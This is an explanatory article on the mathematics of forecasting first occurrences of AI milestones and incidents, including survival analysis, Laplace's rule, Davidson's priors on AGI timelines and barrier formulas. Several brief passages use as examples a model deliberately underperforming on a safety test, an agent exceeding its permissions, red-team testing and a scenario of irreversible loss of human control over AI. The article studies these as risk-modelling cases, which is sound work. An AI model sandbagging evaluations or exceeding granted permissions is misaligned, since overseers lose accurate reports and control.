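# Estimating When an AI Milestone or Incident Will First Occur: Hazard, First-Passage and Extreme-Value Methods

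## What a first-occurrence forecast asks

A first-occurrence question is whether an event will happen at least once before a deadline. During 2026, for example, traders on the prediction market Polymarket could bet on whether any AI model would score at least 1550 on the Chatbot Arena by December 31. The Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Under the rules reproduced in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, the answer is yes if any model reaches the score by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on that day, and no otherwise. Many questions about AI have this form, such as whether an AI agent will cause a serious accident this year. The mathematics for answering them is older than AI. Medical statisticians use it to study how long patients live, engineers to study when machines fail, and physicists to study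 record values.

A question about what will be true on a particular date differs because earlier results don't decide it. Kalshi, another prediction market, lists a contract on which company's model will lead the coding table of the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026. When 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) described the contract in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held first place with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94. A company could still lose first place and regain it before the deadline. The Arena question, by contrast, is settled the first day a model's score reaches 1550, even if the score falls to 1545 the next week. The probability that a score is at or above a threshold on a date therefore cannot exceed the probability that it has reached the threshold by that date.

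In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) call events with a scheduled resolution "time-fixed" and unscheduled events, which can happen at any moment, "time-varying". Control of the US Senate after the 2022 election is time-fixed, and Emmanuel Macron dissolving the French National Assembly before his term ends is time-varying. The forecasting platform Metaculus opened an AI question of each type on June 11, 2025. The time-fixed question, *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), is about the US lead on AI benchmarks on January 1, 2027. The time-varying question, *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), is about when an AI first reaches that score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks.

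An unscheduled event can settle a question long before the deadline. Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (2024) opened on January 11, 2024 with a window of almost three years and resolved yes after five weeks.

### Event time, survival and hazard

The event time T is the time from the day of the forecast until the event first happens. If the event never happens, T has no finite value. Hoga and Lehmann therefore place all the leftover probability at the end of the window, where it means "later or never".

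The survival function S(t) = P(T > t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. On the RE-Bench question, the combined forecast of 13 people put a 25% chance on a score of 1.5 by September 4, 2026, 50% by March 31, 2027 and 75% by October 22, 2027, and left 0.9% for dates after 2029. The survival function is therefore 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 on those three dates, and 0.009 at the end of 2029.

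The hazard rate λ(t) is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened before. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the hazard rate added up from 0 to t. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) derives the link between hazard and survival in a few steps. The probability density of the event time, f(t), equals the hazard rate times the probability of no event so far, so f(t) = λ(t)S(t). The density is also the speed at which survival falls, so f(t) = −dS/dt. Together these give dS/dt = −λ(t)S(t). The solution that starts at S(0) = 1 is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), and therefore

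P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)).

This probability depends only on the total hazard over the window. A hazard confined to one month gives the same probability for the year as a steady hazard with the same total.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each month until it occurs. The chance of twelve months without it is 0.98¹² = 0.785, so the chance that it happens within a year is 21.5%. Over three years the chance is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or 51.7%. A 2% monthly chance corresponds to a hazard rate of −ln 0.98 = 0.0202 per month, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.242 after one year and 0.727 after three.

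Adding the monthly chances would give 24% and 72%. These sums are too high because they count the later months in full, even though the event may already have happened. The error grows with the monthly chance. In *Cognitive Biases*, a chapter of notes for a forecasting course, Dworkin and Steinhardt use the example of a 15% monthly chance of a magnitude 4 earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such earthquake in a year is about 86%, while addition would give an impossible 180%.

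The formula also gives the hazard implied by a forecast. Between September 2026 and March 2027, the RE-Bench survival function falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The cumulative hazard therefore rises by ln(0.75/0.50) = 0.41 over those 6.8 months, an average of about 0.06 per month. Over the next 6.7 months, survival falls from 0.50 to 0.25, so the hazard averages about 0.10 per month. As long as no AI had reached the score, the forecasters expected the chance of one reaching it in the next month to keep rising.

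### Thresholds and the running maximum

Many AI questions concern a number that has to reach a threshold. Write X(t) for the number, b for the threshold and M(t) for the running maximum, the highest value that X has reached up to time t. If the top Arena score touches 1550 at some moment before t, then the highest score up to t is at least 1550. Conversely, if the highest score up to t is at least 1550, there was a moment before t at which the score got there. "The threshold is reached by t" and "the maximum up to t is at least the threshold" are the same event, and so

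P(T ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ b).

The survival function of T is then the probability that the maximum is still below b. *Survival probability of a run-and-tumble particle in the presence of a drift* (2021) shows that this holds for any random process, no matter how its values depend on one another.

Prediction markets use the identity implicitly. Robinhood's *AI capability growth this year?* is about the maximum score an AI model would reach on the Arena leaderboard before January 1, 2026, and its contracts ("at least 1500", "at least 1550" and "at least 1600") are on whether a score crosses a threshold by then.

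A set of such prices gives a rough distribution for the maximum. In the Polymarket series, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* lists 1500 at 100%, 1550 at 26.5%, 1600 at 13% and 1650 at 10.5%. Subtraction gives a 73.5% chance that the year's highest score falls between 1500 and 1550, 13.5% for 1550 to 1600, 2.5% for 1600 to 1650, and 10.5% for anything higher. It is hard to believe that anyone who had considered the question would think a score above 1650 about four times as likely as one between 1600 and 1650. The 1650 contract had drawn only about $7,000 of trading, so the odd shape probably reflects a lack of traders.

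The identity is also what connects three families of models, which start from different ends of the same problem.

Hazard-rate models work with H(t) directly, without modeling what produces the event. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ and S(t) = exp(−λt). *ForesightFlow* (2026), a framework for measuring information leaks on prediction markets, uses this version as a deliberately weak baseline. The baseline assumes only that the chance of the event in the next instant stays the same while no information arrives. More complex versions let the hazard rise or fall.

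First-passage models describe how X(t) moves and derive the event time T from its path, as the first moment X reaches b. In the medical use that Lee and Whitmore (2007) describe in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, X is a patient's health, which doctors often cannot observe directly, and the clinical event occurs when health first reaches a critical level. For an AI benchmark, a forecaster would supply the trend in the best score, the size of its random movements and the distance to the threshold, and a barrier formula would turn these into a probability.

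Extreme value theory studies the largest of many draws. If N draws are independent and each stays below b with probability F(b), then all of them stay below b with probability F(b) raised to the power N. This is the 2%-a-month calculation again, with draws in place of months and −N ln F(b) in place of the cumulative hazard. F(b) is hard to estimate when b is higher than anything yet seen, so the theory supplies standard shapes for the tail. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, explain that the maximum of many independent draws, after rescaling, follows one of only three limiting distributions. They also show that these results fail for strongly correlated series such as a random walk, in which each value starts from the previous one. A million unrelated queries to a chatbot are much closer to independent draws than successive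 best scores on a benchmark, which behave more like a random walk and are better suited to a first-passage model.

### Milestones, incidents and warning signs

Most milestones depend on a measure that tends to rise, such as a benchmark score or the length of task that an AI can complete. The hazard of crossing a distant threshold is close to zero until the measure gets near it. The rising hazard in the RE-Bench forecast fits this pattern. A constant monthly rate would put too much probability on the early months.

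Incidents depend more on exposure, which is how much opportunity an event has to occur. Lee and Whitmore point out that a survival model can use an operational measure instead of calendar time. For an accident involving AI agents, a natural measure might be the number of agents at work or the hours they run. If the 2% monthly chance holds for today's number of agents and companies double that number halfway through the year, the chance of at least one accident that year rises from 21.5% to 30.5%, even though the risk per agent is unchanged.

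A public report of a warning sign requires exposure, and then someone has to notice the sign and report it. Suppose the sign is a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test. If this behavior has a 2% chance of occurring in any month, and developers notice and report half of the occurrences, the chance of a public report is 1% per month and 11.4% within a year. A question that resolves no at the deadline is weak evidence that the behavior was absent, since the developers may have missed it or not disclosed it.

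An event can be recognized well after it happens, even when nobody hides it. If recognition takes three months, only events in the first nine months count toward a one-year question, and the probability in the 2%-a-month example falls from 21.5% to 16.6%. In *Whether Is Not When*, a study of Polymarket prices, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) date each event by the first web report that meets the market's rule. They avoid the resolution time because it depends on the platform's procedure, in which any participant can dispute an outcome and holders of a digital token then vote on it.

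An event often has no single date. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes an attempt to recover event times for 1,151 Polymarket markets. The attempt did not reach the required confidence for 709 of them (61.6%). The paper attributes most of these failures to the nature of the events, such as negotiations that ran for days or products that companies launched in stages. AI capabilities often arrive in stages too, so a question about them must specify which stage counts.

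### Checking a forecast

Forecasters can test their probabilities for consistency before anyone knows the outcome. An event that happens by June has also happened by December, so its probability cannot fall as the deadline moves later. This rule does not apply to questions about the state of things on a particular date. For example, a company may well have a better chance of leading LiveBench in December than in the following March. Dworkin and Steinhardt advise forecasters to answer the same question for several horizons and compare the results.

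Polymarket often lists one question with many deadlines, a set that Fan and colleagues call a deadline ladder. It listed 63 deadlines for a US strike on Iran in 2026. On February 21, the contract for February 28 traded at 0.20, the one for March 31 at 0.63 and the one for December 31 at 0.75. A later contract should not trade below an earlier one, because an event that happens by the earlier deadline has also happened by the later one. Across 12,573 daily readings of such ladders, a later contract traded more than 0.02 below an earlier one only 0.6% of the time.

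The other rule concerns a fixed deadline D as time passes. If the event has not happened by time t, the remaining probability is

P(T ≤ D | T > t) = 1 − exp(−(H(D) − H(t))),

and with no news it should normally shrink, because less hazard remains. In the 2%-a-month example the chance of the event within the year starts at 21.5%, stands at 11.4% after six quiet months and is 2% at the start of the last month. Today's forecast has to equal the average of next month's possible forecasts. There is a 2% chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%, so in the other 98% of cases it must slip, here to 19.9%. A forecaster who stays at 21.5% month after month is in effect raising the hazard each time. News can justify that, for instance when a benchmark score climbs faster than expected.

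The Iran contract for February 28 followed this path closely. It traded near 0.6 on January 30, at 0.20 on February 21 and at 0.07 on February 27, the day before the strike. A constant daily hazard fitted to the January price, counting days through the end of February 28, gives 0.22 and 0.06 for the later dates. The price could therefore have fallen this way without any news that made a strike less likely, and on February 21 traders still put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75%.

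One strike is not enough to judge whether 0.07 was a poor forecast. That requires checking the calibration of many forecasts, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Hoga and Lehmann, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, call a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events assigned a 30% chance occur 30% of the time in the long run.

Censoring makes calibration harder to measure for first-occurrence questions. An event time T is censored when it is only partly observed, usually because the event has not happened yet and we know only that T is later than today. Take 100 questions with three-year deadlines, each about an event with a 2% monthly chance. A well-calibrated forecaster gives each a probability of 51.7%. After one year, about 21 will have resolved yes and none will have resolved no, because a question can resolve no only at its deadline.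 Anyone who counted only the resolved questions would find that every event happened and conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were far too low.

Hoga and Lehmann call this a "surprisingly early bias". They avoid it by keeping only questions whose outcome had to be known by August 2024, when they collected their data. They therefore exclude the question about a frontier Chinese model, which resolved yes in February 2024 but had a deadline at the end of 2026.

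## Hazard-rate models

A forecaster using a hazard-rate model must estimate the hazard. If an event has happened many times, the obvious estimate is the number of occurrences divided by the years of observation. For an event that has never happened, that estimate is zero, however short the record.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace raised this problem in a 1774 article and again in an 1814 book. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past 1,826,213 days, or about 5,000 years. Bayes, Price and Buffon had given slightly different answers before him, according to *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026).

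Call each opportunity for the event a trial. Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of producing the event, but nobody knows p. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. If the chance is p, then n trials in a row without the event have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a quiet record makes low values of p more plausible. After n such trials the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal 1. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average of p under this density:

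P(event on the next trial) = ∫ p(n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives the opposite case, where the chance of another success after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2). In Laplace's example, the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215.

For a longer window, the forecaster multiplies each trial's chance of no event, updating that chance after every trial without an event. Most of the factors cancel, so the chance of no event in the next m trials is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

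*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers date the field's start to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is then 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

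Davidson considered this figure too high. Before any trials have been observed, Laplace's rule gives the event a 50% chance of occurring on the first one. Under the rule, the scientists at Dartmouth would have had to assign a 50% probability to AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* identifies this starting probability as the reason the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

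The answer also depends on how finely one divides time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. Under Laplace's rule, a seismologist who counts the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. A colleague who counts it as ten yearly trials gets 11/21, or 52%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend a continuous-time formula, in which the chance of no event during a further time t, after a time T without one, is 1/(1 + t/T).

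For AGI, with T = 64 and t = 16, the formula again gives a 20% chance. It doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it still in effect assumes that the event is fairly easy. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose the starting assumption. Laplace's rule works as if, before the real trials began, the forecaster had seen two imaginary ones, a success and a failure. Davidson's version has v virtual successes among v/f virtual trials, so that the chance on the first real trial is f. After n real failures there are still v successes, now among v/f + n trials, and the next-trial probability is

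v/(v/f + n) = 1/(1/f + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case f = 1/2 and v = 1. The larger v is, the less each failure lowers the forecaster's initial estimate. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the annual chance to 1/200 with v = 1, to 1/110 with v = 10, and to 1/1100 with v = 0.1. Davidson found the update with v = 10 implausibly small and the update with v = 0.1 implausibly large, and mostly used v = 1. This choice also makes f easy to interpret, because a first-trial probability of 1/N then gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

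The choice of f matters much more. Davidson estimated it from several classes of comparable events. The record of ambitious research fields suggested about 1/300 a year on a conservative reading, or a 25% chance within a century. Notable mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. After 64 failures, that central value falls to 1/364, and the chance of AGI in the following 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%.

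The start date matters too, but only if f is fairly large. The table shows Davidson's probabilities of AGI by 2036, with one trial per year and v = 1.

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

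A forecaster who starts with a low f doesn't expect early success, so a few more decades of failure are hardly surprising. The column for 5000 BC is based on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, and it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the estimate for f = 1/300 rose to about 3%.

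Davidson also measured exposure by computation instead of time, counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI training run as a trial. On Davidson's assumptions about prices and spending, that computation grew by a factor of nearly 10¹⁸ between 1956 and 2020, or about 4,100 trials. If the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million, there will be about 770 more trials, and if it costs $100 billion, about 1,470 more. After converting the central 1/300 a year into a chance per compute trial, Davidson got a probability by 2036 of 7% for the cheaper case and 13% for the more expensive one. Adding estimates based on the computation done by brains, together with a later start date, raised the central figure for compute to 15%. A count based on the growth of research effort gave 8%. Davidson's weighted average of all the versions was about 8% by 2036, and plausible inputs gave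 1% to 18%.

These results date from March 2021 and are now mainly of historical interest. As Davidson acknowledged, the framework leaves out evidence about how close AI is to the goal. In the yearly version, a year in which AI improves enormously but falls short of AGI is just one more failure. With f = 1/300, such a year would lower the annual chance from 1/364 to 1/365.

### Hazards that rise with capability

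Counting trials in compute lets the hazard per year rise when compute grows faster, but the chance per trial never rises. A chance that never rises is hard to defend for a catastrophe caused by AI, because a more capable system can do more damage and is harder to control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) therefore makes the hazard depend on capability, in an economic model where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

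Gan measures capability by an index F, which is 0 when an AI can fully automate software engineering and 1 when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If development goes at full speed, the hazard per unit of capability is b·exp(κF), where b sets the overall level and κ sets how steeply the hazard rises. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the upper half of the index, which is three times as much as in the lower half. This requires exp(κ/2) = 3, or κ = 2 ln 3, so the hazard per unit of capability is nine times as high at F = 1 as at F = 0.

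The level comes from a second assumption, that the total probability of catastrophe is 75%. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Integrating the hazard from 0 to F gives

H(F) = (ln 4)(9ᶠ − 1)/8, with f = F in the exponent.

At the halfway point, 9 to the power 1/2 is 3, so the cumulative hazard is a quarter of ln 4, or 0.347, and the probability of a catastrophe by then is 1 − exp(−0.347), or 29%. The probability is 12% a quarter of the way up and 52% three quarters of the way up. If development passes the halfway point without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the remaining half is 65%. With a constant hazard per unit of capability and the same 75% total probability, that chance would be 50%.

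The hazard rises more steeply per month than per unit of capability, because capability accelerates in Gan's scenario. Development takes 18 months at full speed and reaches the halfway point after about 15. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, roughly 250-fold, because the hazard per unit of capability grows ninefold and the speed of progress grows 28-fold. If the same total hazard were spread evenly over the 18 months, the chance of a catastrophe by the halfway point would be 69% instead of 29%.

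Slowing down reduces the total hazard only if safety research more than offsets the added exposure. Half of the hazard in the scenario comes from using a model of a given capability and accumulates with every month at that level. The rest comes from each advance in capability, regardless of speed. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A 12-month pause at the start would then reduce the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493 and add 0.018 during the pause, for a total probability of 40%.

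That benefit follows from the calibration, since Gan chose the 8.3% so that the pause would produce 40%. The 40%, the 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while the share of hazard in the upper half is Gan's own assumption. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of catastrophe risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same calibration, so the agreement between the three papers adds no evidence for those numbers.

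Other people's estimates are much lower. Gan mentions the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% estimate for AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. If the total were 25% and the shape stayed the same, the probability by the halfway point would be 7%.

### Uncertainty about the rate

When forecasters disagree this much about a hazard, averaging their rates and putting the average into the formula gives too high a probability. Suppose the hazard rate is either 0.01 or 0.20 per year, with equal probability. Over ten years the low rate gives a 9.5% chance of the event and the high rate gives 86.5%, so the forecast should be 48%, the average of the two. Using the average rate of 0.105 would give 65%.

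The discrepancy arises because probability cannot exceed 1. Raising a high rate further adds little to a probability already near its limit, so the high rate counts for more in an average of rates than in an average of probabilities. There is almost no difference over a short window, and for the first year the correct mixture gives 9.6% and the average rate 10.0%. The mistake becomes serious when someone extends a sound one-year forecast over a decade as if the rate were known.

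Such a mixture also makes the hazard appear to fall, even though the true rate is constant. The forecaster's hazard starts at 0.105. Five years without the event are much less likely if the rate is 0.20 than if it is 0.01, so after five such years the probability of the high rate drops from 50% to 28% and the forecaster's hazard drops to 0.063. After ten years without the event, it is 0.035. The hazard falls because the forecaster comes to think the low rate more likely. Laplace's 1/(n + 2) declines for the same reason, as years without the event shift belief toward lower rates.

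The same arithmetic applies to a population of AI systems. If half have a hazard of 0.20 and half have 0.01, the dangerous systems fail early, leaving mostly safe ones. The failure rate among the survivors falls even though no system has improved.

### The dispute over AI agents' failure rates

Researchers ran into this problem in 2025 and 2026 when they studied how AI agents fail at long tasks. The time variable in their analyses is task length, measured by how long a human needs for the task, rather than calendar time. The data come from METR, an AI evaluation organization that had agents attempt tasks ranging from seconds to many hours.

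In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its probability of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and its half-life would be the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. Under this model, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a half-life of 59 minutes, that would be 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

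Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), to the METR data. Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard is constant (k = 1), falls (k < 1) or rises (k > 1) over time. Every model had a k below 1. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the constant hazard. Ord put the typical k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

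Predictions depend heavily on the choice of curve. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant hazard implies 99% success on tasks of 52 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds. On four-hour tasks, the constant hazard gives 6% success and the Weibull curve 20%. METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but its estimate of the task length for 99% success was about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows which curve is right at that level of reliability.

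A mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length can produce a falling curve even if the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works on each task. Ord raised a version of this point in 2025, about people of different ability. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the curves fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a constant or even rising hazard within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53.

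Zhao used the agreement between two runs of the same task to separate differences among tasks from changes in the hazard within a task. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If it always solves half of them and never solves the rest, two runs of the same task will both succeed half the time. If it has a 50% chance on every task, both will succeed a quarter of the time. If the hazard within tasks is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the hazard rises within tasks, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours.

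Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the runs suggested a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models. In the newer release, they suggested a rising hazard for three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way.

This conclusion assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that such an assumption can fail. When the language model Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of simple calculations, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs if the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 if the chain continued to 48. Longer tasks may therefore be harder from the beginning, which would look like a rising hazard. It remains unknown whether the hazard rises or falls within a task, and knowing this would not show whether an accident involving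 AI agents is more likely next year than this year.

### Several developers

Many forecasts concern whether any developer will do something, and that probability depends on how strongly the developers' outcomes are correlated. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of reaching a milestone this year. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If their outcomes are fully dependent, so that either all succeed or none does, the chance is 5%.

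*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives general limits for N agents that each have probability q of an event. The chance of at least one event lies between q and the smaller of Nq and 1. For the five developers, the range is 5% to 25%. The upper limit applies if no two succeed in the same year, for instance because the first success ends the contest.

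AI developers are unlikely to be independent, since they use similar methods and hardware and learn from each other's publications. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods are good enough for the milestone. If they are, each developer has a 25% chance of reaching it this year, and if they aren't, nobody can. Each developer's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or 15.3%. If one developer fails, each of the others' chances drops from 5% to 3.9%, because the failure is evidence that current methods aren't good enough. Secrecy would not restore independence, since, as Bouke notes, agents that don't communicate can still fail together if they share an environment or an underlying model.

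A forecaster who starts from an industry-wide estimate has to divide it among companies instead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan splits the cumulative hazard in the 75% scenario equally among three companies. Each company's share is 0.462, which means a 37% chance of causing the catastrophe if it were developing AI alone. A fourth company with the same hazard would raise the total probability to 84% if the others did not change their behavior. If the industry's total hazard were fixed, a fourth company would leave the probability at 75%. Gan considers both possibilities, and the probability formula does not determine which is correct.

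### Competing events

A competing event is one that makes the target event impossible. For example, a benchmark's operators may close it before any model reaches the threshold, or a company may withdraw a product before it causes an accident.

Let e be the chance per trial of the target event and h the chance per trial that anything, including the target event, ends the process. For the target event to happen on trial t, the process has to survive t − 1 trials and then end in the right way, which has probability e(1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these terms over K trials gives the formula that Bouke uses for an AI agent that may finish its task, stop safely or exceed its permissions:

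P(target event within K trials) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

If the accident again has a 2% monthly chance, and there is also a 3% monthly chance that the company withdraws the product, then h is 5%. The probability of the accident is then 18.4% within one year and 33.7% within three, compared with 21.5% and 51.7% without withdrawals. The probability of the accident cannot exceed e/h, which is 40% here, however long the window is.

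The three-year probability for forecasting whether the accident will happen is 33.7%, which accounts for the chance that the product is withdrawn first. Treating withdrawn products as censored, as though their accidents might still come later, gives 51.7%, which is too high for this forecast because it is the chance if companies never withdrew anything. Engineers may still want that number to judge how dangerous the product is.

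The ratio e/h alone doesn't determine the probability for a short window. Bouke compares two agents, each as likely to finish a task as to exceed its permissions on any attempt. The probability of exceeding permissions within ten attempts is 9% for an agent with a 1% chance of each outcome per attempt, and 45% for an agent with a 10% chance of each. The formula also assumes the chances stay constant. A near miss could lead a company to withdraw a product just when an accident has become more likely, and a forecaster would then have to estimate both hazards month by month.

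### When there are no past cases

A record without events makes high hazards implausible but barely distinguishes between low ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behavior. Suppose that a model responds harmfully to either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and that 520 test prompts produce no harm. This result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. An evaluator who began with even odds would still put the chance of the higher rate at 44%. The evaluator would need about 6,000 responses, all harmless, for the result to be only a twentieth as likely at the higher rate.

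A record without incidents also cannot show whether the hazard is about to rise. In Gan's scenario, there is a 71% chance that no catastrophe occurs in the first 15 months. If none does, Sevilla and Erdil's formula puts the chance of a catastrophe in the last three months at about 17%, while the scenario implies 65%. No observation up to that point could settle which estimate is closer to the truth, because both are compatible with 15 months without a catastrophe.

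Laplace recognized this limit. After giving the odds for the sunrise, he added that they would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood the principle behind the days and seasons. For some AI milestones, a measured trend toward the threshold can provide part of that understanding. Forecasters still have to use judgment to set the hazard rate for a catastrophe with no precedent.

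## First-passage models

A first-passage model treats a measured number as a trend plus random movement and works out when it first reaches a threshold. Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models*, mention several uses of these models, including the time until a stock hits a price, a neuron fires or a person reaches a decision. The usual starting point is Brownian motion with drift,

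X(t) = μt + σW(t).

Here μ is the trend per unit of time, σ is the size of the random movements, and W(t) is standard Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. After time t, X has a normal distribution with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t.

### The reflection principle

Take a walk with no trend, so that μ = 0, and a threshold b above the starting point. A walk that ends above b must have touched b on the way. From the moment of the first touch, the walk is as likely to go up as down, so half of the walks that touch b end above it and half end below. Each path that touches b and ends above it has an equally likely mirror image, which is the same up to the first touch and upside down afterwards. The chance of touching b is therefore twice the chance of ending above it:

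P(T ≤ t) = 2[1 − Φ(b/(σ√t))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Mistakes* applies this to a Metaculus question about whether the Dow Jones would close above 35,000 before August. On July 13, with 18 days left, the index stood near 34,400, 600 points short. Its daily changes had a standard deviation of 266 points. Over 18 days that grows to 266 × √18 = 1,129 points, so the threshold was 0.53 standard deviations away. The chance of ending above it is 29.7%, and the chance of touching it is about 59%. The blog's own figures for touching it are 58%, from a rougher bound, and 56%, from resampling the year's actual daily changes. At the time, its author had forecast 43% and the Metaculus community 37%.

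The author attributed the low forecast to relying on an average. The average time for a driftless random walk to reach either of two barriers is the product of its starting distances from them, divided by σ². With zero as the lower barrier, that is 34,400 × 600/266², or 292 days. An event that takes 292 days on average seems unlikely to happen within 18 days.

But half of such walks cross within about 11 days. Roughly one in ten takes longer than 292 days, and some of these fall far below the start and take years to return. Those few walks account for most of the average. If the lower barrier were at 20,000 instead of zero, the average would drop to 122 days, but the chance of crossing within 18 days would hardly change. With no lower barrier, the average would be infinite. Answering a question with a deadline therefore requires the distribution of the crossing time, because the mean can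 be a very poor guide.

### Adding a trend

With a trend, the two mirror-image paths are no longer equally likely. A path that ends a distance d below b is less likely than its mirror image, which ends d above b, by a factor of exp(−2μd/σ²). Adding up the paths that touch b and end below it, with this factor included, gives the second term of the barrier formula:

P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − b)/(σ√t)) + exp(2μb/σ²) Φ((−b − μt)/(σ√t)).

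The first term is the chance that the number is above b at the deadline, and the second is the chance that it touched b earlier and fell back. The two terms are equal when μ = 0, which gives the reflection principle again. If the trend is upward, T follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, with mean b/μ and standard deviation √(bσ²/μ³). If the trend is downward, the chance that the number ever reaches b is exp(−2|μ|b/σ²).

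The formula helps explain why other forecasters' simulations in the stock example gave only 30% to 40%, which the example's author could not understand. Markets close on weekends, so only 12 of the 18 days were trading days. The question also counted only closing values, not brief crossings during the day. A standard correction moves the barrier 0.58 daily standard deviations further away. With that correction and the index's average gain of 9.6 points a day, the formula gives 56% for 18 trading days, the same as the resampling, but 46% for 12. The forecast of 43% was close to the 12-day figure, so it was better than its author came to believe, even though the index did cross.

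*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

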